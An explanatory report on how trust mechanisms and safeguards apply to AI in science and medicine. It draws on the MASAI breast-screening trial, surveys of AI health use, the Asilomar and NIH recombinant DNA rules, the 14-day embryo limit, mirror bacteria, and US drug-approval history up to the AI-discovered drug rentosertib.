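# Trust mechanisms and safeguards for rapid AI progress in science and health

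## What AI now does in science and medicine, and what relying on it requires

Trust mechanisms are arrangements that give people good reason to rely on a system they cannot fully inspect, such as clinical trials, audits and proof checks. Safeguards are measures that prevent or limit harm from a system. They can apply to the system itself, to access to it, or to what people do with its output. Both are much older than artificial intelligence (AI), but they matter for AI now because AI systems produce theorems, drug candidates and medical advice faster than people can check them.

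According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and OpenAI published the computer-checked solution in September 2026. The same month, Insilico Medicine gave rentosertib, a lung drug that AI helped to find, to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually comes before a request for approval. *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI* (Noble, 2026) describes robotic chemistry assistants that can in theory run around the clock. Noble, an engineer who works on medical images, expects most AI in science to assist researchers for the foreseeable future, but that forecast already looks outdated for mathematics.

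Breast screening is a well-documented example of AI in patient care. The final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, came out in January 2026. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, a commercial AI product scored the mammograms of about half the women from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read the 10s. The other women had the standard double reading. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 29% more detected cancers and 44% less reading work in the AI group. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were also 12% rarer in that group, but the trial set out to show only that AI-supported screening was no worse, which is the safer reading. The case for relying on this software rests on the comparison between these two large groups of women,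 not on an understanding of how it arrives at a score.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on something, and trustworthiness is whether that reliance is warranted. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) makes this distinction precise enough to test. It says a person trusts an AI model to keep a "contract" (some stated behaviour, such as giving correct diagnoses) if the person believes the model can keep it and accepts the risk that it will not. Trust therefore requires something to be at stake. The model is trustworthy to that contract if it can in fact keep it.

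The contract has to be explicit because the same system may deserve trust for one task but not for a similar one. Naked Capitalism's *Half of AI Health Answers Are Wrong Even Though They Sound Convincing* (2026) describes a test of 21 leading models on medical diagnosis. Given only a patient's age, sex and symptoms, which is usually all a patient at home can provide, the models failed to suggest the right set of possible conditions more than 80% of the time. Accuracy rose above 90% when the models also had examination findings and laboratory results.

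Jacovi and colleagues consider trust in a model warranted only when the model's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by measuring how much people trust a model, making the model worse, and measuring again. If people's trust came from a polished interface, it will not change. By this definition, a person can have unwarranted trust in a good model and be right only by luck.

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) describes trust by comparing how trustworthy a person believes a system to be with how trustworthy it is. Over-trust, where people believe a system is more trustworthy than it is, leads them to misuse it, while under-trust leads them to leave a useful system unused. Raising trust is therefore a poor goal in itself. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'* that the aim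 should be trust "intelligently placed and intelligently refused".

O'Neill had also argued, in the 2002 Reith Lectures excerpted as *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, that people need trust only where guarantees or proofs are missing. By that standard, the four fields above require very different amounts of trust. A reader of a computer-checked proof needs very little trust in whoever or whatever found it, while a patient has no comparable way to check a diagnosis.

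### What people say and what they do

Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report a survey of more than 5,500 US adults that Gallup and West Health ran from October to December 2025. A quarter had used AI for health information or advice. Among those who had done so in the past 30 days, 33% said they trusted it, 34% distrusted it and the rest did neither. Only 4% strongly trusted its accuracy. Yet 14% said that AI's advice had led them to skip a visit to a doctor or other provider during that month, and 11% said that AI had recommended something they believed to be unsafe. (The survey's projection of 14 million skipped-visit adults looks high, since 14% of a quarter of American adults is nearer 9 million.)

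O'Neill's lectures warn against judging whether people trust something by what they tell pollsters. Someone who really mistrusts tap water buys bottled water, and most people who complain about institutions go on using them. But conduct is evidence of trust only where people have a choice, and some AI users have little. In households earning under $24,000 a year, 32% said they had used AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, against 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. People who cannot pay for a doctor may rely on AI out of necessity. The larger group, the 59% of recent users who consult AI before seeing a doctor, seem to be relying on it a little and then checking, which is quite sensible.

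Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* cites a March 2026 poll by KFF, a health-policy research organisation, in which about 42% of those who had used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a professional. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) found that the share of US adults open to AI in their own care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in January 2026, while 51% said they had used AI for an important health decision without consulting a professional. The 51% figure conflicts with Gallup's finding that only a quarter of adults have ever asked AI about health. Differences in wording may explain much of the gap, but it is still a reason not to rely on the exact figures from any one of these polls.

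Scientists show the same mixture of use and doubt. *Researchers have their say on what research integrity means* (Evans, 2026) reports a survey by the academic publisher Elsevier in which 22% of researchers called AI tools trustworthy and 74% said so of peer-reviewed research. In the same survey, 58% used AI for work, according to The Medicine Maker's *Are researchers learning to trust AI*. A separate survey by the publisher Wiley, covered by Futurism, found that the share of scientists worried about fabricated answers rose from 51% in 2024 to 64% in 2025, even as use rose from 45% to 62%. Their worry seems reasonable given how these tools behaved at the time.

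In Elsevier's survey, 59% of respondents said automatic references would raise their confidence in AI tools, but a reference is good evidence only if the cited work exists and supports the claim. Fierce Healthcare mentions a letter in *The Lancet* that reported more than 4,000 fabricated references across nearly 2.5 million recent biomedical papers. The rate is low, but trusting an answer because it has citations, without checking them, is the same mistake as trusting it because the tool has a good interface.

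### Too much trust and too little

Surveys of trust can't show whether that trust is warranted unless the quality of the advice is also measured. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients, had the now very old model GPT-3 answer them too, and asked four physicians to grade its answers. The physicians put 56% in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group. About a hundred lay readers then rated a selection of answers without knowing the source. On a five-point scale of trustworthiness, the accurate AI answers averaged 4.26, the inaccurate ones 4.06 and the doctors' own 3.85. The difference between the last two is within the noise, so readers trusted inaccurate AI answers about as much as doctors' answers.

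Readers in the study also made the opposite error. They trusted accurate AI answers less when the answers were truthfully labeled as AI than when they were labeled as a doctor's. The label made no such difference for inaccurate AI answers.

The physicians who set the accuracy grades in the over-trust study, however, knew that the answers came from AI. Six other physicians, who graded without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'. Some of the answers graded "inaccurate" may therefore have been no worse than what the doctors wrote, and the lay readers may have been less gullible than the paper's title suggests.

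Wrong advice that appears to come from AI can mislead even experienced professionals. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Wrong suggestions would probably lower accuracy in a clinic too, but the experiment can't show by how much, because the experimenters made up the suggestions and chose a high error rate.

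Doctors can also gain too little from good AI advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with a chatbot and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The chatbot working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without one. The obvious explanation is that the physicians trusted the chatbot too little, but they may also not have known what to ask it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* refers to later work in which doctors seemed to gain more when they had training in AI. Patients have a similar difficulty, which tests of the model alone would miss. In research that Naked Capitalism describes, chatbots alone reached the right medical answer almost 95% of the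 time, but members of the public using them did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people without a chatbot.

### What a trust mechanism has to supply

Patients seem to care about the right thing, which is how well the AI performs. Ana Bracic, who measured what influenced patients' choices and trust, told EndoAI (2026) that performance mattered more than governance or having a clinician in the loop. But a patient cannot observe performance in a single consultation, so someone else has to produce the evidence, and the patient has to trust whoever produced it.

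Jacovi and colleagues call this reliance on a system's record, rather than on its visible reasoning, extrinsic trust. It means trusting the evaluation, which is warranted only if a system cannot pass without being able to do the job. The evaluation can use expert opinion, test sets or data from real use, each with its own weakness. Experts may misjudge, as the physicians in Shekar's study perhaps did. A test set may not resemble later cases. Data from real use are realistic but become available only after people have been exposed to the risk.

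Peer reviewers usually evaluate scientific work, but Noble notes that they cannot verify an AI model by reproducing it, so they depend on the authors' description. Noble adds that opaque models make a wrong conclusion easier to accept, particularly when it matches what the researcher hoped to find. More checking does not always solve the problem. O'Neill complained that officials auditing British public services chose indicators because they were easy to measure, and that hospitals and schools then worked to those indicators. AI developers face the same temptation when they train towards a benchmark.

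### Where a safeguard can sit

Evidence that a system usually works doesn't show what happens when it fails or when someone misuses it. Safeguards against failure and misuse can be put in five places.

- In the model: its developer trains it to refuse certain requests, or keeps dangerous material out of its training data.
- In access to the model: the developer gives some capabilities only to vetted users, an arrangement known as trusted access.
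- In checks on its output: a radiologist reads the scan as well, or a small trusted program verifies the proof.
- At the physical or clinical step that follows: a surgeon waits for a biopsy, a pharmacist reviews a prescription, or a company that makes DNA to order examines the request before filling it.
- In monitoring after release: someone counts the failures. Breast-screening programmes do this when they record cancers that appear between rounds.

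These safeguards differ in what they depend on. A refusal trained into one company's model has no effect on another company's model. A check at the physical step works whichever model the person used, or if they used none, but it protects only against harms that require that step. The Dratsch experiment is a reason for caution about output checks in medicine, where they seem the natural default, because a reader who sees the machine's suggestion first is not an independent check. Monitoring catches harms that nobody foresaw, but only after some of them have happened.

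### Acting before the capability exists

Most of these measures are easier to design once people have seen the system fail, but there are three ways to act before it does.

A fixed rule forbids or requires something from a set date, whether or not anyone can do it yet. It is simple to state and enforce, but the people writing it have to guess correctly what to restrict or require, and when. A conditional commitment is a promise to apply a stated safeguard if a stated capability or event appears. For example, a developer might promise to restrict access to a model if it can give real help to someone making a biological weapon. This requires less foresight about dates, but it depends heavily on measurement, because the safeguard won't be triggered if a test misses the capability. It also depends on whether the developer keeps the promise when doing so is expensive. The third option is to build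 an institution or testing system in advance, with staff, methods and preferably legal powers, and leave specific decisions until they are needed. This leaves room for judgement, but an agency without the power to stop anything may end up only describing the problem.

All three are responses to the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in 1980. While a technology is new, society can steer it easily but does not know what its effects will be. Once the effects are clear, the technology is so entrenched that steering it is slow and expensive.

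Governments, companies and scientists have tried each of these approaches, from the gene-splicing rules of the 1970s to the DNA-screening policy that the United States issued in November 2026, so there is a record as well as theory by which to judge how well they work. The questions for each case are when the rule was written, whether the capability had arrived by then, what the rule relied on, who enforces it, and what happened.

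## Gene splicing and embryo research: rules written before the capability arrived

In the early 1970s molecular biologists learned to join genes from unrelated species, and in 1974 they agreed to hold off on some of the experiments this made possible. In 1990 British lawmakers made it a crime to keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, although no laboratory could do this yet.

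Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. They usually put it into a bacterium, which copies it as it multiplies. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the first alarm to one planned experiment. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Part of the plan was to put such a hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed that part after consulting colleagues.

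The worry spread in June 1973, when Herbert Boyer told a conference about an enzyme that leaves matching ends on the DNA it cuts, so pieces from different sources can join. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge.

### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

In July 1974 Berg's committee published its answer in a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One type gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take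 place. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, they all observed the pause.

The capability had already arrived by then, since one group had put toad DNA into *E. coli*. The scientists were early only in that they acted before any known harm and before the technique had spread beyond a few laboratories.

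About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what should replace the pause. They disagreed a good deal. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the pause without the detailed restrictions one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. On the last evening, a law professor explained to the scientists how courts might hold them liable for accidents, and mentioned that the secretary of labor might gain authority over their work. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the next day only four or five people, including Watson, voted against it.

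Participants at the meeting faced a circular problem, since nobody could measure the danger of these organisms without making some. *Trust in Science* describes containment as the solution, because it let researchers study the hazards while limiting the damage if the fears proved correct. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) said in the conference report, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk, and set out precautions for each. They also wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning and to change as knowledge improved, and they advised against some experiments for the time being.

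### Physical and biological containment

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. NIH (1976) noted when it released the guidelines that they were stricter than the Asilomar statement. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains how they worked.

NIH defined four levels of physical containment, which keeps organisms inside the laboratory. P1 was ordinary good practice in microbiology. P2 and P3 added special procedures and equipment, such as safety cabinets and lower air pressure than in the surrounding building, so that air flowed inwards. P4 required an isolated facility built for dangerous microbes.

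Biological containment relies on organisms that would not survive an escape. EK1, the lowest level, required K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not normally settle in the human gut, with carrier DNA that rarely passes to other bacteria. EK2 required researchers to genetically weaken the bacterium or the carrier DNA and show in laboratory tests that the inserted genes almost never survived outside special conditions. EK3 required the same result in animals, including humans or other primates.

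NIH always required both physical and biological containment, so that each could make up for a failure of the other. This was sensible because the two fail for different reasons. Safety cabinets and filters depend on people using them properly, while a bacterium that cannot live outside the laboratory still cannot do so when a technician makes a mistake.

The level depended mainly on where the DNA came from. For "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher inserts a random mixture of an organism's DNA fragments into *E. coli*, the requirements included these:

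| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Primates | P3, or P4 | EK3 with P3, or EK2 with P4 |
| Birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Lowest-hazard bacteria that naturally swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |

Primate DNA required the strictest containment because it was the most likely to carry viruses or genes that could affect people. As of January 1977, nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so work with primate DNA was possible only in the few P4 laboratories. Researchers who purified a piece of bird DNA to 99% and showed that it was free of harmful genes could drop one containment level, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1.

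NIH prohibited some experiments at any level of containment. Its researchers could not use DNA from the more dangerous disease-causing organisms, insert genes for very powerful toxins such as botulinum, or release any recombinant organism into the environment. They also could not grow more than ten litres of a culture known to make a harmful product, unless the advisory committee made an exception. The British guidelines of the same year did not prohibit any experiments outright.

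NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) said that confidence in the rules rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists" because there was so little experience to go on.

### Enforcement and loosening

NIH could enforce the guidelines because it paid for the research. The guidelines covered NIH's own laboratories and about 25,000 grantees and contractors. Applicants for recombinant DNA grants had to estimate the hazard in their applications and certify that suitable facilities existed, and each institution had to set up a committee to check the facilities. Other federal agencies then applied the same rules to the scientists they funded.

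Congress never turned the guidelines into law. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* counts at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, none of which passed. Fredrickson, then NIH's director, preferred guidelines to law because NIH could revise them more easily.

*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) records that NIH revised its rules often. At the end of 1978 NIH eased them and added a formal procedure for changing them, with public notice of each proposal at least 30 days before an open meeting. In January 1980 it lowered the physical containment required for many experiments with the K-12 strain, which about 80% of all studies used. In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts from the guidelines. That year David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, and Allan Campbell proposed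 making the guidelines voluntary. In February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

The case for loosening the rules rested partly on the lack of accidents. That is rather weak evidence about a rare disaster, since a few years of cautious experiments would probably pass without one even if the risk were real. Knowledge of the bacterium itself was better evidence. At Asilomar, two British scientists had already presented experiments in which K-12 seldom passed genes to other gut bacteria, and participants at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth concluded that turning the strain into a dangerous pathogen was not a serious hazard. NIH didn't substantially relax the rules until more than a year later, so researchers probably worked under some unnecessary restrictions in the meantime.

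### Fourteen days

A US government ethics board proposed the 14-day limit on embryo research in 1979, the year after the birth of Louise Brown, the first baby from in vitro fertilisation (IVF). According to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*, keeping embryos alive was still so difficult that 14 days seemed more than enough time for research. In Britain, a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock endorsed the limit in 1984, and Parliament put it into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990.

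The limit was set at 14 days because the primitive streak, a structure that marks where the brain and spinal cord will later form, appears at around day 14 or 15. After that an embryo can no longer split into twins, so some people see it as the point where an individual begins. *Legal protections for in vitro embryos in Paraguay and comparative contexts* explains that the Warnock committee declined to decide when an embryo becomes a person and relied heavily on the embryologist Anne McLaren for the science. People who disagreed about the status of embryos could still accept the limit, and an inspector could check it by counting days. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* found in 2018 that almost every country whose regulations specifically permitted embryo research used a version of the limit.

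The rule had little practical effect until 2016, when one American and one British team grew embryos for close to 14 days. Both stopped by day 14 or when the primitive streak formed. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* notes that the British team was obeying the law, while the American team was following an international norm. Later teams seem to have stopped too. *The beginning of becoming a human* (2024) reports that every published experiment gave the point at which the work ended, but this evidence comes from the researchers themselves, and anyone who had gone further would have had good reason not to publish.

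When the limit began to matter, scientists argued for changing it. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many countries and journals follow, removed growing embryos past 14 days from its list of prohibited research and called for public discussion. This did not change British law. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, recommended a new legal maximum of 30 days. Researchers would have to justify a time limit for each project going past 14 days, and the national regulator would approve and monitor it. The extra time would let researchers study how the neural tube closes and how organs start to form, which the Council hopes will lead to fewer miscarriages and more successful IVF.

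Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, thinks this sequence shows that the rule may never have been a moral constraint. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she argues that the limit barely restricted scientists while they could not reach it, and that they asked for an extension as soon as they could. She adds that scientists also made the promises of medical benefit that persuaded the public. Norah Fogarty, a researcher at King's College London, replies that the limit is a question for society and that the review consulted the public, including a citizens' summit of 110 people.

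Smajdor is right about the 26 years before 2016. But in the ten years since, researchers who could probably have gone further have stopped, or at least reported stopping, so the rule has held back research. Deciding when the rule should change is a more serious difficulty. NIH could relax its gene-splicing rules when the danger turned out to be smaller than people had feared, but no experiment can show that 14 days was too strict, because the limit was never an estimate of danger.

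### Objections to Asilomar

The most obvious objection to Asilomar is that scientists wrote the rules for their own research. Berg chose the participants, and nearly all were molecular biologists. During the meeting, Science for the People sent an open letter demanding public participation, but the conference never formally discussed it. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff later objected that NIH had a conflict of interest, because it both funded most of the research and regulated it.

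NIH partly fixed this by opening the advisory committee's meetings to the public and, at the end of 1978, adding 14 members, six of whom were not biologists. Fredrickson had doubts about lay members but came to think they eased the political conflict. The scientists had also been stricter with themselves than pure self-interest would predict. Still, Baltimore's later attempt to make the guidelines voluntary suggests why researchers should not have been left to decide alone.

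Critics also say Asilomar left out commerce and weapons. The conference report did warn that large-scale industrial use might cause serious problems later, and a few company scientists attended. But NIH's guidelines did not bind private companies. Johnson says most complied voluntarily, while the National Library of Medicine says the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies used their powers to make them comply. Either way, there were few companies to deal with at the time.

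In 1982 the advisory committee considered a ban on using recombinant DNA for weapons, but decided that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered the subject. The convention had come into force a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The Soviet Union was a party to it but secretly ran a large biological weapons programme, which Russia admitted in 1992. Conditions on American research grants could hardly have prevented this, and the programme shows how much of the danger lay outside the Asilomar rules.

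It is also hard to prove that the rules prevented anything. The National Library of Medicine says that three decades of recombinant DNA research produced no accidental epidemic pathogen. This might mean that containment worked, or that there was little to contain. For ordinary work with K-12, it seems more likely that there was little to contain, because NIH exempted that work in 1981 and no epidemic followed. The record provides much less evidence about the experiments that NIH had banned, since researchers did few or none of them.

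Fredrickson replies that a fair judgement should use only what people knew in 1975, so it should not count either the absence of disasters or the enormous benefits that came later. This is fair to the participants, but a government deciding whether to copy them also needs to know the harm caution can do. Scientists were arguing about that before the pause. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes a January 1973 conference on virus hazards at which Francis Black of Yale warned that safety measures would delay the control of cancer, and said it might be worth accepting five or ten deaths to avoid the delay. Watson answered that the dead might be people with no part in the research. The containment rules avoided the worst of this choice because they let most of the work continue.

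### The gene-edited babies of 2018

The first children with edited genes were born in China at the end of 2018. The scientist He Jiankui had altered them as embryos. Other scientists condemned the work, but they could do so only after the children were born. A Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison in 2019.

Defenders of early rules can reply that this was a failure of enforcement. In Britain, embryo research needs a licence, a regulator monitors it, and breaking the 14-day limit is a crime. That is a good reason to back norms with law where the harm would be permanent, although a determined person can also break a law. Norms mainly restrain people who care about their standing in the field. The American team that stopped in 2016 evidently cared about theirs, which is probably why a norm was enough in that case.

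### Why these rules were workable

The 1974 pause was feasible because few people had to agree to it. Seven scientists, including Berg, planned it in a one-day meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and they knew most of the relevant laboratories. Today gene splicing is routine and researchers order DNA from companies, so newer safeguards focus on checking those orders.

Public funding largely took the place of a law. It let NIH check plans before an experiment began and gave it a penalty that scientists took seriously. However, this approach works only on people who need the money.

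Clear rules also helped. The 14-day limit on embryo research is the better example, but with NIH's tables, most researchers didn't have to judge for themselves how dangerous an experiment was, because they could look up the source of their DNA and find the containment level they needed.

Planned revision made it easier to accept strict rules at the start. The 1976 gene-splicing guidelines included a review at least once a year, and later changes show that this commitment was real. The embryo limit had no comparable provision and has stood unchanged in British law for 36 years. That stability may have reassured the public, but it also meant that Britain started debating a new limit only after researchers had reached the old one.

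### Mirror-image bacteria

Scientists are now trying to stop another kind of research, the creation of mirror bacteria, before it becomes feasible. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, and living things use mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and the predators that normally eat bacteria might be unable to digest it.

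*Alerte à la biologie miroir*, in CNRS Le journal, reports that a group of 38 scientists warned against making mirror organisms in December 2024. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), the synthetic biologist John Glass says that almost everyone agrees with them. But prevention is proving harder than this agreement suggests. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions in June 2026. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND in November, says that mirror life does not yet exist but that scientists might be able to develop it in 10 to 30 years. AI could well shorten that time.

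Like the embryo limit in 1990, a ban on making a complete mirror organism would restrict little research today, since nobody can make one. The Asilomar approach of making the organism under containment and learning from it looks much less attractive here, because a single escape might be irreversible. Choosing where to set the limit is hard because individual mirror molecules are useful and might lead to better medicines, but some of the methods for making them could also bring a mirror cell closer. A rule that forbids only the finished bacterium would allow all of those steps, but setting the limit much earlier would block research unrelated to building one.

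## Drug trials: rules written after disasters, now applied to drugs found with AI

Congress twice strengthened American drug law after a medicine had killed or injured people, whereas the scientists who wrote the gene-splicing rules acted before their work had harmed anyone. Regulators now use the resulting drug approval system to decide whether drugs found with AI can go on sale, though it was not designed with AI in mind.

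### Two disasters and two laws

Doctors had safely used sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a tablet and a powder before the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling it as a liquid in 1937. The company's chief chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but never tested whether it was poisonous. The law didn't require such a test. More than 100 people in 15 states died (105 according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*), many of them children with sore throats.

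A few animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists, who recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The FDA could seize the product and charge the company with misbranding because the name "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine notes, the agency would have had no legal grounds to act.

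A bill to replace the 1906 drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to *Part II* of the FDA's history of itself. The deaths got the bill moving and changed its contents. From June 1938, companies had to show that a new drug was safe before they could sell it.

That law soon helped protect Americans from a danger lawmakers had not foreseen. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and then in dozens of other countries, harmed babies when women took it early in pregnancy. By most estimates, about 10,000 children had missing or shortened limbs or other injuries, and many died in infancy. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the company for better safety data and never cleared the drug for sale. The company had meanwhile given samples to more than a thousand American doctors, and the FDA later counted 17 affected births.

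Thalidomide led to the Drug Amendments of 1962. As in 1938, a bill was already pending, and the scandal gave it the votes to pass. The best-known change, requiring companies to prove that a drug works using "adequate and well-controlled investigations", wouldn't have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. Other parts of the law did address what had gone wrong. The FDA now had to approve each drug actively, where previously an application took effect if the agency failed to object in time, and researchers generally had to get patients' consent before giving them experimental drugs.

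### The drug lag

Critics soon argued that the new rules were also causing deaths. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain in the early 1970s and found that many useful drugs reached British patients first, a gap that became known as the "drug lag". The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half after 1962, and concluded that the law did consumers more harm than good. Regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because the victims of a bad drug are usually easier to identify than the people who die waiting for a good one.

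Heart drugs were the critics' strongest example, and they supported both sides. Wardell argued that practolol, a beta blocker that British doctors used after heart attacks, could save thousands of American lives a year. But practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and other tissues, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. A large Norwegian trial later showed that another beta blocker, timolol, did prevent deaths after heart attacks, and the FDA approved it for that purpose in 1981. The delay in approving a beta blocker for these patients therefore probably did kill people.

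Defenders of the 1962 law replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before it passed, and that it fell in other countries too. They also pointed out that patients lose nothing when a useless drug is kept off the market. The FDA reviewed about 3,400 products introduced between 1938 and 1962 and found that roughly 1,050 lacked good evidence that they worked.

Much of the lag has since gone, although the efficacy requirement has stayed. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan from the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), says that over half of all new drugs now launch first in the United States. This suggests that a good part of the old delay came from a shortage of staff, and hiring more is much easier than changing the standard of evidence.

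### Why a trial works without an explanation

In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide which patients get the drug and which get a placebo, an inactive copy. With enough patients, the two groups will be similar in age, severity of illness and everything else, including things nobody measured. If the trial is also double-blind, neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug, so their hopes can't affect the results. Any difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must then come from the drug.

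The comparison is equally good evidence whether a chemist designed the drug from a theory or software picked it for reasons that nobody can reconstruct. This makes the trial a trust mechanism well suited to AI. It is also a clear case of what Jacovi and colleagues call extrinsic trust, which is based on a system's record.

Even a good explanation of why a drug should work can mislead. In the 1980s doctors often gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived a heart attack, because these heartbeats were a known warning sign of sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo. The drugs had suppressed the irregular beats as intended, but 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

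A trial tests only the question its designers chose, in the kind of patients they enrolled and for as long as they followed them, and its results are reliable only if the investigators reported them honestly. Understanding the drug also matters before the trial starts, because someone has to judge whether it is safe enough to give to the first volunteer.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause that gradually scars the lungs. According to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, its developer, Insilico Medicine, used an AI program called PandaOmics to rank possible biological targets and propose TNIK, an enzyme. It then used another program, Chemistry42, to generate and refine a small molecule that blocks TNIK. Pulmonary Fibrosis News' *IPF treatment ISM001-055 safe, improves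 lung function, data show* reports that the drug reduced scarring and improved lung function in mice, and that healthy volunteers in New Zealand and China tolerated it well in Phase 1 trials.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the Phase 2a trial, the first test in patients. According to BiopharmaTrend's *AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor Shows Lung Function Gains in IPF*, the researchers enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China and assigned them to a placebo or to one of three regimens for 12 weeks: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, or 60 mg once a day. Each group had about 18 people. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath.

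Patients on 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98.4 millilitres, while those on placebo lost 20.3. A real gain would be impressive. In the main trials of nintedanib, an existing drug for the disease, patients on placebo lost more than 200 millilitres over a year, and nintedanib roughly halved that loss.

But the averages are very uncertain. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports a 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, from a gain of 10.9 to a gain of 185.9 millilitres in the 60 mg group, and from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6 in the placebo group. A rough calculation from these ranges puts the difference between the groups at about 119 millilitres, with an interval from just below zero to around 245, so the drug may work very well or hardly at all. The 60 mg group also had the best result of three, and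 the best result among several small groups tends to overstate the real effect because it is usually partly due to luck.

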